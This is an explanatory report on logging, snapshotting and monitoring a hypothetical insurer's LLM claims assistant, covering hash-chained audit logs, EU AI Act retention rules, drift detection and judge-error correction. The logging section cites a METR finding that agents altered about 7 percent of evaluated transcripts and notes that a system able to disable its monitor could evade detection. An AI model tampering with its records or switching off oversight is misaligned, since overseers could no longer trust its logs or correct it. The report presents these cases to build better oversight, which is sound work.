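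Ojewale and colleagues build their three-layer design around such a chain. The capture layer collects events from the software that trains, deploys and runs a model. The store layer appends each event to the chained log. The use layer lets auditors check the chain and filter it, for example to see everything that happened to one deployment between two dates. Every event has the same core fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

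Their main addition to ordinary logging is to record human decisions in the same log. Each approval, temporary exemption from a control or formal statement of compliance becomes an entry, with the name of the person responsible, the reasons and any conditions. If the insurer used this design, its log could show that edition 9 of the policy documents went live on Monday morning and that the person who approved it had waived the usual check of the search results.

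The researchers also wrote a small open-source Python library to show that the design is feasible. It uses SHA-256 hashes, and its checking function recalculates them and reports the position of the first mismatch. For a live system, it records each response time and hashes of the request and response, and can also store a short preview of the text. The paper describes the library as easy to add to existing software, but gives no measurements of speed or storage and no results from a real organization or a simulated attack. The library supports the claim that such a log can be built, but the paper doesn't show how well one would work at 20,000 conversations a day.

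The paper also slightly overstates what the chain can do when it says that replaying it can confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the log. A plain chain cannot reveal entries missing from the end, as the deletion of entry 3 shows. The full design allows for digital signatures and outside timestamps, and an insurer that wants evidence for a dispute should use at least one of them.

### What a hash chain cannot show

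A hash chain protects only the entries that reach it. If the software crashes before it records a tool call, the log shows no gap. If a faulty clock or a deceptive program supplies a false entry, the chain preserves that entry unchanged. Even a correct sequence does not establish a cause, since the document update may have come just before the first wrong answer by coincidence.

Comparing two independent records can expose some of these faults. Each night, the insurer can match the new claims in the claims database against the tool calls in the assistant's log. If the database shows 1,003 claims from the assistant and the log shows 1,000, the assistant opened three claims that aren't in its log. This check takes almost no work and would catch faults that no hash could. It doesn't work for conversations that ended without a claim, because they are recorded only in the assistant's log.

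A log is trustworthy only if the system it describes cannot change it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had made small-scale changes to about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

The claims assistant is much less capable than those agents, but the precaution is simple enough to take anyway. A separate program should record each request and response as it passes, using an account that the assistant cannot access. That account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. The programs that score conversations and raise alerts need the same separation, because a system that can switch off its monitor could avoid detection without altering the log. The log should include the model's own description of what it did as output, but an investigator should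 not accept that description as evidence that the action took place.

### EU rules on logging and retention

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (as amended, in Osborne Clarke's text) requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and significant changes to the system, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer.

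Article 12 lists specific fields for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Everyone else has to work out which events are relevant. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn this and related articles into a checklist. They found that the Act gives limited practical guidance, particularly to companies that build on another company's model and cannot get the technical details they need.

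Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance, which probably include insurers, must instead keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. A regulator can get access to logs that a provider controls by making a reasoned request.

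Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, these start on the postponed dates and probably won't cover the claims assistant. Six months is still a sensible starting point for the insurer, but it may be too short. A customer whose claim is refused in January may not complain until September, and if the insurer keeps logs for only six months, it will have deleted the conversation by then.

Keeping everything for longer conflicts with privacy law. A conversation about a claim can include an address, an injury and the name of a neighbor who never agreed to be recorded. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. In many cases it also lets people have their data erased. Article 2 of the AI Act preserves these rules, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies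 unless data protection law provides otherwise.

The two laws are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because Article 12 requires logs of relevant events but does not expressly require the full text of every message. The insurer still needs the text to judge whether an answer was right, so it has to justify keeping the text on separate grounds and decide how long that justification lasts.

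Deleting an entry breaks a hash chain, so the insurer can keep the customer's words in a separate store and put only a hash of them in the chain. It can then erase the words without affecting the chain. Someone could still guess a short text, such as a policy number, and check the guess against its hash, so the insurer should mix a random value into each text before hashing it and delete that value along with the text.

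### Keeping less, and what it costs

Storage is rarely an obstacle at this scale. If each of the 20,000 daily conversations takes 40 kB, the log grows by 0.8 GB a day and reaches about 146 GB after 183 days, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Even a wasteful log with the complete prompt in every entry would need only about 805 GB. Customer privacy and the damage a leak would do are better reasons to keep less.

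Sampling means keeping only some conversations. With a random 1 percent, the insurer would store 200 a day and could still estimate the rates of common errors. But when a customer complains, the conversation has a 99 percent chance of not having been kept. An error that happens twice a day would appear in the sample about once every 50 days. The insurer could do better by keeping every conversation in which the assistant opened a claim, plus a random share of the rest. The software can apply this rule only when a conversation ends, so it has to hold the whole conversation until then. If the assistant were high-risk, throwing away most of its logs within six months would probably break Article 26.

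Redaction keeps every conversation but removes names, policy numbers and medical details, which can also remove evidence. If the software blanks out policy numbers, nobody can tell that the assistant opened a claim on a stranger's policy. Replacing each number with a consistent code lets reviewers see that two policies differ, but the data remains personal while anyone holds the key to the codes. Automatic redaction also makes mistakes. If each conversation contains one name and the software finds 99 percent of them, 200 names a day remain in the log.

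Under tiered retention, older logs keep less detail. The insurer might keep full conversations for 30 days (24 GB), entries without the text for six months, and daily totals for several years. If a fault is discovered after the first month, the wording of the conversation is already gone. This is likely when harm develops slowly or complaints arrive late. Staff therefore need a way to exempt conversations under open investigation from deletion.

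Aggregate analysis limits what people see of individual conversations. In Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024, a model summarizes each conversation, and software groups similar summaries. A model then describes each group, leaving out identifying details, and the system drops groups that are too small. For the insurer, a similar tool might reveal a new cluster of questions about fences that nobody had thought to look for. It would be poor at finding a single disastrous conversation, because the minimum group size that protects individuals also hides rare events. Analysts also depend on the model's summaries, which may repeat a wrong answer about cover without flagging it. The software must still process the original conversations, so the insurer needs a lawful reason to process them and a rule for deleting them afterwards.

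Tiered retention is the best basis for the claims assistant's logging policy because it keeps every conversation available during the weeks when most canceled claims are discovered. The insurer could also redact the logs after the first month and use aggregate analysis to look for problems that its indicators do not cover. It has good reason to have staff read only a sample of the conversations, but little reason to limit storage in the same way.

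## Saving snapshots of the model, its settings and its outputs

The log of the fence conversation records that the claims assistant was using version 12 of its instructions and edition 9 of the policy documents. To use those numbers, an investigator needs copies of both, which the system snapshot provides. The snapshot cannot show how the assistant answered, so the insurer also needs output snapshots, which are the assistant's saved answers to the insurer's reference set.

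### What a system snapshot contains

| Component | What to save |
|---|---|
| Model | The weights file and its hash or, for a hosted model, the provider and the full dated version name |
| Instructions | The complete text, including any templates that the software fills in |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit, amount of reasoning and any seed |
| Document store | The documents, the search index and the settings that produced the index |
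| Tools | The code of each tool and the description of it that the model receives |
| Filters | The rules and their version |
| Code | The exact version of the software that connects the other parts, including outside libraries |

If the insurer leaves a setting blank, the provider's default applies, and the provider can change that default. Anthropic lowered one such default in Claude Code in March 2026. The insurer should therefore set every value itself, even when it wants the default value.

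Saving the documents in a document store is not enough to repeat an old search. Search software cuts each document into passages and builds an index of them. According to *Reproducing an AI Decision Eighteen Months Later*, a post on the personal software blog TianPan.co, teams often rebuild this index with different passage lengths or a different matching method, so the same documents can produce different search results.

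Ojewale and colleagues would also record where the organization got the model, who authorized its use and what its license restricts.

### When to take snapshots

The insurer should take both kinds of snapshot before and after every change. The second snapshot shows what the staff installed, which may differ from what they planned. The insurer should also take snapshots on a schedule, perhaps a system snapshot every night and an output snapshot every week, because staff forget to report small edits and the provider may not announce its own changes.

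The third time to save a snapshot is when somebody declares an incident. In the fence problem, staff should spend a few minutes copying the system as it is before they put edition 8 back. Restoring it quickly is right for the customers, but without the copy staff may never be able to reproduce the fault.

An output snapshot with 200 prompts and ten answers to each takes 2,000 requests, a tenth of the assistant's daily number of conversations. The insurer must connect the tool to a test copy of the claims database during these runs, or the prompts will open real claims.

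### Finding a cause, settling a dispute and undoing a change

Suppose that Sunday's and Monday's system snapshots differ only in the edition of the policy documents. The timing makes edition 9 the most likely cause of the wrong answers, but it could be a coincidence. To find out, the insurer can load Monday's snapshot into a test system, swap in edition 8 and ask the fence question 20 times. If the wrong answers stop, edition 9 caused them. If they continue, the insurer should look for other causes, including changes at the provider. When several components have changed, staff can swap them back one at a time.

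Snapshots also help when a customer disputes an old answer. The log holds the answer the customer received, which TianPan.co rightly treats as the essential record because it is the only version that affected anyone. With a snapshot, the insurer can rerun the question on the old system to see whether that answer was typical. If 19 of 20 reruns repeat the mistake, other customers probably got the same wrong answer, and the insurer should look for those customers.

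Finally, the insurer can roll back by restoring the components from an earlier snapshot. A rollback doesn't cancel claims the assistant has already opened, and it can bring back old faults. If edition 9 introduced new terms that took effect on Monday, restoring edition 8 will lead to wrong answers about them. The insurer can also roll back only the parts it holds.

### Why the insurer can name a hosted model but not keep it

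Providers often offer a hosted model under a general name, which points to the current version, and under dated names, which are supposed to keep pointing to the same version. The insurer should request the model by a dated name. Even then, the insurer has no copy of the model, because the weights stay on the provider's servers.

Major providers offer a hosted model for roughly 12 to 18 months before marking it for retirement, according to TianPan.co. Their notices give the retirement date and migration instructions, but almost no information about how the replacement's behavior differs. If a customer complains two years after an insurer refused a claim, the insurer may have saved every other component from that day but be unable to rerun the decision because the model is no longer available.

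Sometimes a model's old name still works but leads to another model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. Together AI listed the change in its public changelog, but customers who didn't read it could have missed this.

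Before a developer retires a version of its model, the insurer should run its reference set on that version more times than usual, because the saved answers will soon be the only evidence of how it behaved. The insurer could instead use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. It could keep the weights indefinitely, but it would have to run the model on its own servers to be sure of what it was using.

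### Why the same snapshot can give different answers

Even a complete snapshot may not reproduce an answer word for word. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes two causes. One is the deliberate randomness in how the software picks each word. The software generates it from a starting number called a seed, so reusing the seed removes this cause. The other is variation in the server's arithmetic, which the seed does not control.

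Because of rounding, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When the same request gets different results, the main cause is the changing load from other customers, which can change the order of addition. Many engineers blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will normally return the same results.

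Hardware also affects how consistent a model's results are. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper, reports tests in which moving a model from two graphics processors to four generally made its results less consistent, while larger batches made them more consistent. Calculating with more digits removed most of the inconsistency. An insurer that rents its model cannot see or choose the number of processors, the batch size or the number of digits.

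An insurer that runs its own model has more control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that makes answers repeatable in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability a tractable engineering problem. It cites LLM-42, a system that enforces repeatability only for selected requests, so the overhead is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic. The insurer could select the one conversation in 20 that opens a claim, but it would have to do so in advance, because switching on the mode during an investigation cannot recreate an answer produced without it.

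For a hosted model, the realistic aim is to find out how often the system gives a certain answer. Rerunning the fence question twenty times is more informative than rerunning it once, whatever the wording.

### Building the reference set

A reference set of 200 prompts might contain 120 common questions, 50 where a mistake would be expensive, and 30 that the assistant has answered wrongly before. Each prompt needs a written rule for passing. For the fence question, the assistant passes if it tells a customer with a Standard policy that fences are not covered and does not open a claim.

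The insurer should save the assistant's full answers as well as the marks. If it later tightens a marking rule, or replaces the person or program marking the answers, it can mark the old and new answers again under the same standard. Otherwise, lower marks caused by stricter marking would look like a decline in the assistant's performance.

The prompts should go through the whole assistant, because customers' questions do. The insurer can also save the complete text that the model receives for each prompt, including the instructions and retrieved passages, and later send the same text directly to the model. If those answers change, either the provider has changed something or the difference is due to chance.

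### Comparing two output snapshots

Suppose the assistant answers each of the 200 prompts once, and its pass rate falls from 94 percent (188 passes) to 90 percent (180) after a change. The two pass rates would differ a little by chance even if nothing had changed. The typical size of that chance difference, the standard error, is √(0.92 × 0.08 × 2/200), or 2.7 percentage points, where 0.92 is the average pass rate. The fall of 4 points is about 1.5 standard errors (z = 1.5). Chance alone produces a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in seven, so the fall is weak evidence that the change made the assistant worse.

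The insurer might then collect ten answers to each prompt. If the pass rates stay at 94 and 90 percent, the same formula with 2,000 answers on each side gives a standard error of 0.86 points and a z of 4.7. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a million.

This greatly overstates the evidence, because the formula assumes that all 2,000 answers are independent. An assistant that gets the fence question wrong once will probably get it wrong most of the time. In the extreme case, where the ten answers to each prompt always agree, 2,000 answers contain no more information than 200.

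The insurer can fix this by subtracting each prompt's old pass rate from its new one and treating the 200 differences as its data. Suppose 14 prompts went from ten passes to none, six went from none to ten, and the other 180 stayed the same. The average difference is −4 points, as before. The differences have a standard deviation of about 31 points, and dividing that by √200 gives a standard error of 2.2 points. That makes z = 1.8, which is suggestive but far below 4.7.

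That figure applies to whether the assistant has become worse at questions like these. It is easier to tell whether the assistant has changed at all, and here it almost certainly has. Even a prompt with a 50% chance of passing each time would go from ten passes to none only about once in a million comparisons, and 20 prompts changed by that much. The insurer should spread the ten answers over a day, though, because answers from the same minute may share a temporary fault.

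The average can hide changes that cancel out. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave a US medical exam to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, but 12.2 percent of the answers were different. The insurer can instead average the size of the change on each prompt, ignoring its direction, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) do in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* when they compare models on exam questions. Some of that change will be due to chance. To estimate how much, the insurer can randomly shuffle the answers to each prompt between the two dates, recalculate the average, and repeat this a thousand times. If only ten shuffles give an average as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

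A simpler precaution is to take two output snapshots on the same day, before any change, to measure how much the outputs vary at random. When Chen and colleagues put survey questions to two versions of GPT-3.5, 27 percent of the answers differed between versions. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8 percent of the answers changed for the older version and 7.0 percent for the newer one, so randomness could explain only a small part of the difference.

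If the insurer can make more requests, it should usually use them for more prompts. With changes in the same proportions as above, it would need nearly 500 prompts for an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the usual standard (z of about 2). More answers to the same 200 prompts would not help, because each prompt gives the same result every time. In their work on detecting model changes, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues likewise got better results from five prompts with ten answers each than from one prompt with 50 answers.

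### Tests of hosted models for unannounced changes

The study by Chen and colleagues made many people aware that hosted models change, but it compared versions that OpenAI had openly dated March and June 2023. In its best-known test, which asked whether numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Every number in that test was prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". This suggests that the model's behavior had changed without any change in its ability.

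The researchers then added non-prime numbers to their test, and accuracy fell less steeply but still substantially, from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June. The critics may have seen no skill in the March version because they had excluded numbers with small factors, which are the easy ones.

Another measured decline was mostly due to formatting. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June, mainly because the June version put extra marks around the code. With those marks removed, 70 percent of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52 percent in March. The code had improved, but any product that ran it directly would have broken. The claims assistant has the same weakness, since one stray character in the model's request could stop the tool from opening a valid claim. The insurer should therefore score content and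 format separately.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined whether companies that host open-weight models serve them unaltered. They collected answers from each service and from the published weights, and tested whether the answers differed more between the two sources than within each one. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models failed. A failure doesn't necessarily mean deception, because some hosts store the weights with fewer digits to save money, and one of the nine companies had disclosed that it did so.

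Newer methods are cheap enough to run daily or hourly. Log-probability tracking, developed by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, sends the model only the letter "x" and compares the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The method works only with services that reveal those probabilities. These made up 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

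Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that requirement by looking for "border inputs", short prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. At temperature 0, a tiny change to the model can make one of those words disappear from the answers. To find border inputs, they sent random short prompts three times each and kept those that got more than one answer. They found at least one for 78 percent of 131 services.

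Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested for a different problem, resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. They asked models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Each model picks some options more often than others, and these options differ between models. The test asks five such questions 50 times each, compares the answers question by question with 1,000 stored answers from the genuine model, and combines the results so that a large difference on one question counts heavily.

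| Method | Cost | Result in controlled trials |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | Under $1 per test | Detected a typical alteration 77 percent of the time, with ten answers per prompt |
| Log-probability tracking | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Scored a changed model above an unchanged one about 92 percent of the time |
| Border inputs | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Scored a changed model above an unchanged one about 90 percent of the time |
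| Favorite choices (Miao and colleagues) | $0.003 to $0.048 per test | Made the right decision more than 99.5 percent of the time for each of four models |

The last result looks best partly because the task is easier. Replacing a whole model changes its behavior much more than the slight weight adjustments that the two methods above it can often detect. On the border-input benchmark, the best rival method that also used only the model's answers scored 61 percent at the same cost, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *One Token Is Enough* (Brückner, 2026) also tried to identify models from single-word answers, and collected data on 165 models for under $35. With about 120 queries per check, it wrongly accepted 10.6 percent of impostors and wrongly rejected the same share of genuine models, which would mean too many false alarms for a daily check.

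Results from live services are harder to verify. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes in 189 services over more than four months. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, and none involved the 19 OpenAI services. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier cases, two did not reply and two would not give details, although one of these said it made changes regularly. The border-input method flagged eight lasting changes in 53 services over 23 days, including the one Together AI had published. That is about 0.9 changes per service per year in the first study and 2.4 in the second. The studies covered different services and used different alarm thresholds, so neither rate is a good forecast for the insurer's own provider, but a deployer should expect unannounced changes.

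None of these methods can show whether an answer about fences is still right. The insurer can best use them as a cheap daily probe of the model, and run the full reference set when the probe raises an alarm. The probe should go straight to the model, without the insurer's instructions, because Miao and colleagues found that changed instructions or settings often set off their test even when the model was the same. For GPT-6 Sol, large changes such as a new persona set it off every time.

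### How reference sets fail

A reference set goes out of date. If the insurer extends the Standard policy to cover fences, the old rule will mark a correct answer as wrong, so staff need to review the rules with every new edition of the policy. Customers also start to ask about things that nobody thought of when the set was written, such as fires in scooter batteries. The insurer could replace 20 of the 200 prompts each quarter and run the old and new sets on the same day to see how much of any jump in the pass rate came from easier prompts.

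The prompts can also leak into a later model's training data if the provider trains on customers' requests. That model may then learn the answers to the reference set without getting better at anything else. Chen and colleagues avoided older programming problems for this reason and used the 50 newest easy ones on a practice site. The insurer can keep some prompts out of its routine runs and use them only twice a year. If the pass rate rises on the routine prompts but not on the reserved ones, a leak is a likely cause. Each use of a reserved prompt also exposes it to the provider, so the insurer has to replace these prompts too.

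A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize a fixed set of prompts and send them to the old model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to avoid recognizable patterns. But the test needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison, which a customer of a proprietary model doesn't have. The insurer's best defense is to reword some of its prompts for each run and check that the pass rate stays about the same.

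Rare harms are the hardest to catch. An output snapshot with 2,000 answers to only 200 questions is less likely to include a one-in-10,000 error than 2,000 real conversations are, because it covers fewer different questions. If the error occurs only in response to an unusual question, such as one about a dead parent's policy, and the set doesn't include such a question, the insurer could run the same questions every week for years without seeing the error.

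## Finding drift and harmful outputs in live use

A reference set covers only the questions somebody thought to include, so the insurer also has to measure the assistant's performance in real conversations. This is harder because nobody has marked those answers and the worst errors are too rare to find by casual reading.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift in inputs is the easiest kind to measure. The insurer can compare this week's logged customer questions with last month's without knowing whether any answer was right.

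Drift in behavior is harder to isolate. The insurer can track the length of replies or the share of conversations in which the assistant opens a claim, but both also change when customers ask about different things. Rerunning the reference set keeps the questions the same, which separates drift from changes in what customers ask.

People also change how they use a system as they get used to it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that checked clinicians' notes at 15 Kenyan clinics and gave a red warning for serious problems. During the study, the share of visits that initially drew a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent, which the researchers attributed to clinicians learning to avoid the mistakes. Someone tracking only the warnings might have thought the tool had become less sensitive.

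When the relation between inputs and correct answers drifts, comparing old and new conversations will not reveal the fault, because only the correct answers have changed. This happens, for example, if the insurer stops covering fences. The insurer needs true outcomes to find the fault. Canceled claims provide some within three days, but wrong refusals leave no such record.

A system can also change the outcomes that people use to judge it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes this problem in hospitals. If a model predicts a dangerous complication and doctors prevent it, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. The insurer could have the opposite problem if clerks come to trust the assistant. They may approve a claim because the assistant said the loss was covered, and the cancellation rate will fall while the mistakes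 continue.

An older case shows why true outcomes are worth waiting for. In 2021, outside researchers checked a widely used sepsis warning model, sold by the medical records company Epic, against patient records at a Michigan hospital system. The model had missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

It is not clear how common such decline is. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance worsened over time in 91 percent of 128 model and dataset pairs, but warns that this does not predict the share of medical tools that will degrade. Many organizations would not notice if their tools degraded. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1 percent of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection.

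### Measuring a change in inputs

The population stability index compares each category's current share, p, with its baseline share, q. It is the sum of (p − q) ln(p/q) over all categories, where ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no share has changed, and a rise or fall in any share adds to it.

Suppose the insurer's software sorts conversations into three topics:

| Topic | Baseline share (q) | Current share (p) | (p − q) ln(p/q) |
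|---|---|---|---|
| Water damage | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Theft | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Storm damage | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

Analysts usually treat an index below 0.1 as too small to act on. Yet storm questions have grown by half, from 4,000 to 6,000 a day. If the assistant gets 10 percent of storm questions wrong and 1 percent of the others, wrong answers rise from 560 to 740 a day without triggering an alarm.

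The shift isn't due to chance, either. With 20,000 conversations in each period, random variation alone would typically produce an index of about 0.0002. The 0.1 line is a convention that doesn't depend on the sample size or on how much harm a change could do. The insurer should choose its own line and set a lower one for topics where the assistant is weak.

Small topics barely affect the index. If questions about scooter battery fires rose from 20 to 200 a day, the index would be only 0.02. A topic with no baseline cases makes the formula divide by zero, which a separate rule for new categories solves. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of the AI* how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms it developed. The clinic's software raises an alert whenever a new category appears, such as an unfamiliar scanner model, or a measurement falls outside the range seen before.

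### Catching sudden and gradual changes

A control chart, a method from industrial manufacturing, plots an indicator over time against its usual average and two limits, typically three standard deviations above and below. For the canceled claims, the average is 20 a day and the limits are about 7 and 33, so the plan's threshold of 35 works much like an upper limit. The lower limit is also useful, because a day with no cancellations is more likely to mean a broken connection to the claims database than an improvement in the assistant.

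The Mayo team found two faults from counts that fell to zero. One algorithm stopped running because the description attached to a type of scan had changed and the routing software no longer recognized it. The other stopped after a change to the technical architecture, and the team retired it because an alternative was already in use. Neither algorithm had produced a wrong result, so an accuracy check would have missed both faults.

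Control charts are slow to catch small, lasting changes. If wrongly opened claims rise from 20 to 25 a day, the count will reach 35 only about once a month. A CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") chart is faster because it adds up small excesses. The insurer chooses an allowance, usually half the change it wants to detect, here 2.5 claims. Each day it subtracts 22.5 (the usual 20 plus the allowance) from the count and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it goes negative. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a set level, here 22.

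| Day | Canceled claims | Count minus 22.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 27 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 22 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 26 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 28 | 5.5 | 17.0 |
| 7 | 23 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 27 | 4.5 | 22.0 (alarm) |

No single day came near 35. On average, this rule would catch the rise in about nine days and give a false alarm every two or three years, about as rarely as the single-day threshold. This assumes that mistakes are independent, and a week of storms could set off the alarm even if nothing were wrong with the assistant. Researchers have tried CUSUM charts on medical AI, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, but the insurer would have to set the alarm level from its own data.

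Either chart can miss a slow decline if the insurer keeps recalculating the baseline from recent weeks, because the baseline then includes the decline. Mayo prevents this for up to a year at a time by setting its limits for counts from data recorded before the current calendar year.

### How many conversations to read

Suppose staff read 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no harmful ones. If the true rate were 1 percent, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none (0.99 to the power of 300). They can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is not much above 1 percent, but 1 percent of the assistant's traffic is 200 conversations a day. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no harmful conversations, the upper limit on the true rate is 3 divided by the number read. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent, or 20 harmful conversations a day, requires reading about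 3,000 conversations. At three minutes each, that takes 150 hours.

The rule assumes readers notice every harm. If they notice only 80 percent, the true rate could still be as high as 1.25 percent when they find no harm in a sample of 300. The rule also assumes the system stayed the same while staff collected the sample. At 200 conversations a day, a sample of 3,000 takes 15 days, and a fault that began on the last day would hardly show in it.

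The insurer can learn more from the same effort by sampling the conversations where mistakes do the most damage. The assistant opens claims in 1,000 conversations a day. If staff read 3,000 of these and find no harm, they have ruled out more than about one harmful case a day in that group. If they spread the same 3,000 readings over all the traffic and found no harm, there could still be 20 harmful cases a day. The insurer also needs a smaller random sample of the other 19,000 daily conversations, because the targeted sample doesn't cover them.

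### Why most flags are false alarms

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as harmful and harmless conversations. It can check all 20,000 conversations every night, but when harm is rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. For example, if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag about 18 harmful conversations and 200 harmless ones each night.

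| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 200 | 19,780 | 19,980 |
| Total | 218 | 19,782 | 20,000 |

Only 18 of the 218 flagged conversations, or 8 percent, are harmful. That is still far better than random reading, where one conversation in 1,000 would be harmful. Reading all 218 takes about 11 hours a day. But if the insurer used the classifier to block replies automatically, it would interrupt about 11 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

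A stricter setting might catch 70 percent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of the others. Staff would read only 34 flagged conversations a day, 14 of them harmful, but six harmful conversations would go unflagged instead of two. The insurer should accept the extra reading that comes with the looser setting to catch leaks of medical details, but it could choose the stricter setting for rude replies.

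The missed cases are hard to count. With the first setting, about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is harmful, so staff would have to read roughly 30,000 to be fairly sure of finding one. Planting known harmful conversations, as red teamers do, is a more practical way to estimate how many the classifier misses.

### Correcting for the errors of an automated judge

Instead of a purpose-built classifier, the insurer could use a language model as a judge, giving it each answer, the relevant policy and a marking rule, and asking whether the answer is right. Many people report the error rate from the judge's marks as if it were the true rate, which can be badly misleading.

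Suppose the judge marks 14 percent of 2,000 answers about cover as wrong. To check it, claims handlers mark a separate set of answers themselves. They find that the judge catches 80 percent of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 90 percent of right ones (its specificity). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

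true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.70, or 5.7 percent, so most of the answers the judge marked as wrong were right.

The corrected figure has a margin of error, because the insurer has only estimated the judge's accuracy. If the handlers' set contained 100 wrong answers and 200 right ones, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 12 percent. Most of this uncertainty comes from the right answers, because false alarms make up so much of what the judge reports. With 1,000 right answers instead of 200, the margin falls to about 3.4 points. Lee and colleagues recommend marking a small pilot set first and using the results to decide how many right and wrong answers to include.

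If the handlers instead marked 300 random answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 2.6 points. The judge is of little help in estimating an error rate this low. It is more useful for finding individual bad answers among thousands and for detecting sudden changes.

The correction is even less reliable for rare harms. In the classifier example, the formula recovers the correct rate of 0.1 percent from 218 flags only because the false-alarm rate is known to be exactly 1 percent. If that rate were 0.8 percent, the same 218 flags would mean about 65 harmful conversations a day instead of 20. If it were 1.1 percent, the formula would give a negative number.

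Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the error rate that people found in a random sample. It raises that rate if the judge marks a larger share of answers as wrong in the full traffic than in the sample, and lowers it if the share is smaller. If the judge is poor, the adjustment can shrink toward zero, leaving the human estimate. Lee and colleagues show that this method can become biased if the sample differs from the live traffic. Their own method avoids that bias if the judge's accuracy depends only on whether an answer is right.

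That condition can fail when the model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. One measure of a judge's quality is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Applying the same correction to both models could then make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

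The claims assistant could run into this after an update. Suppose its true error rate stays at 5.7 percent, but the new model writes more clearly and the judge wrongly rejects only 6 percent of correct answers instead of 10. With the old correction, the error rate would appear to fall to 0.3 percent. The insurer therefore needs people to mark answers again after each model change, which is also when it most wants a quick answer.

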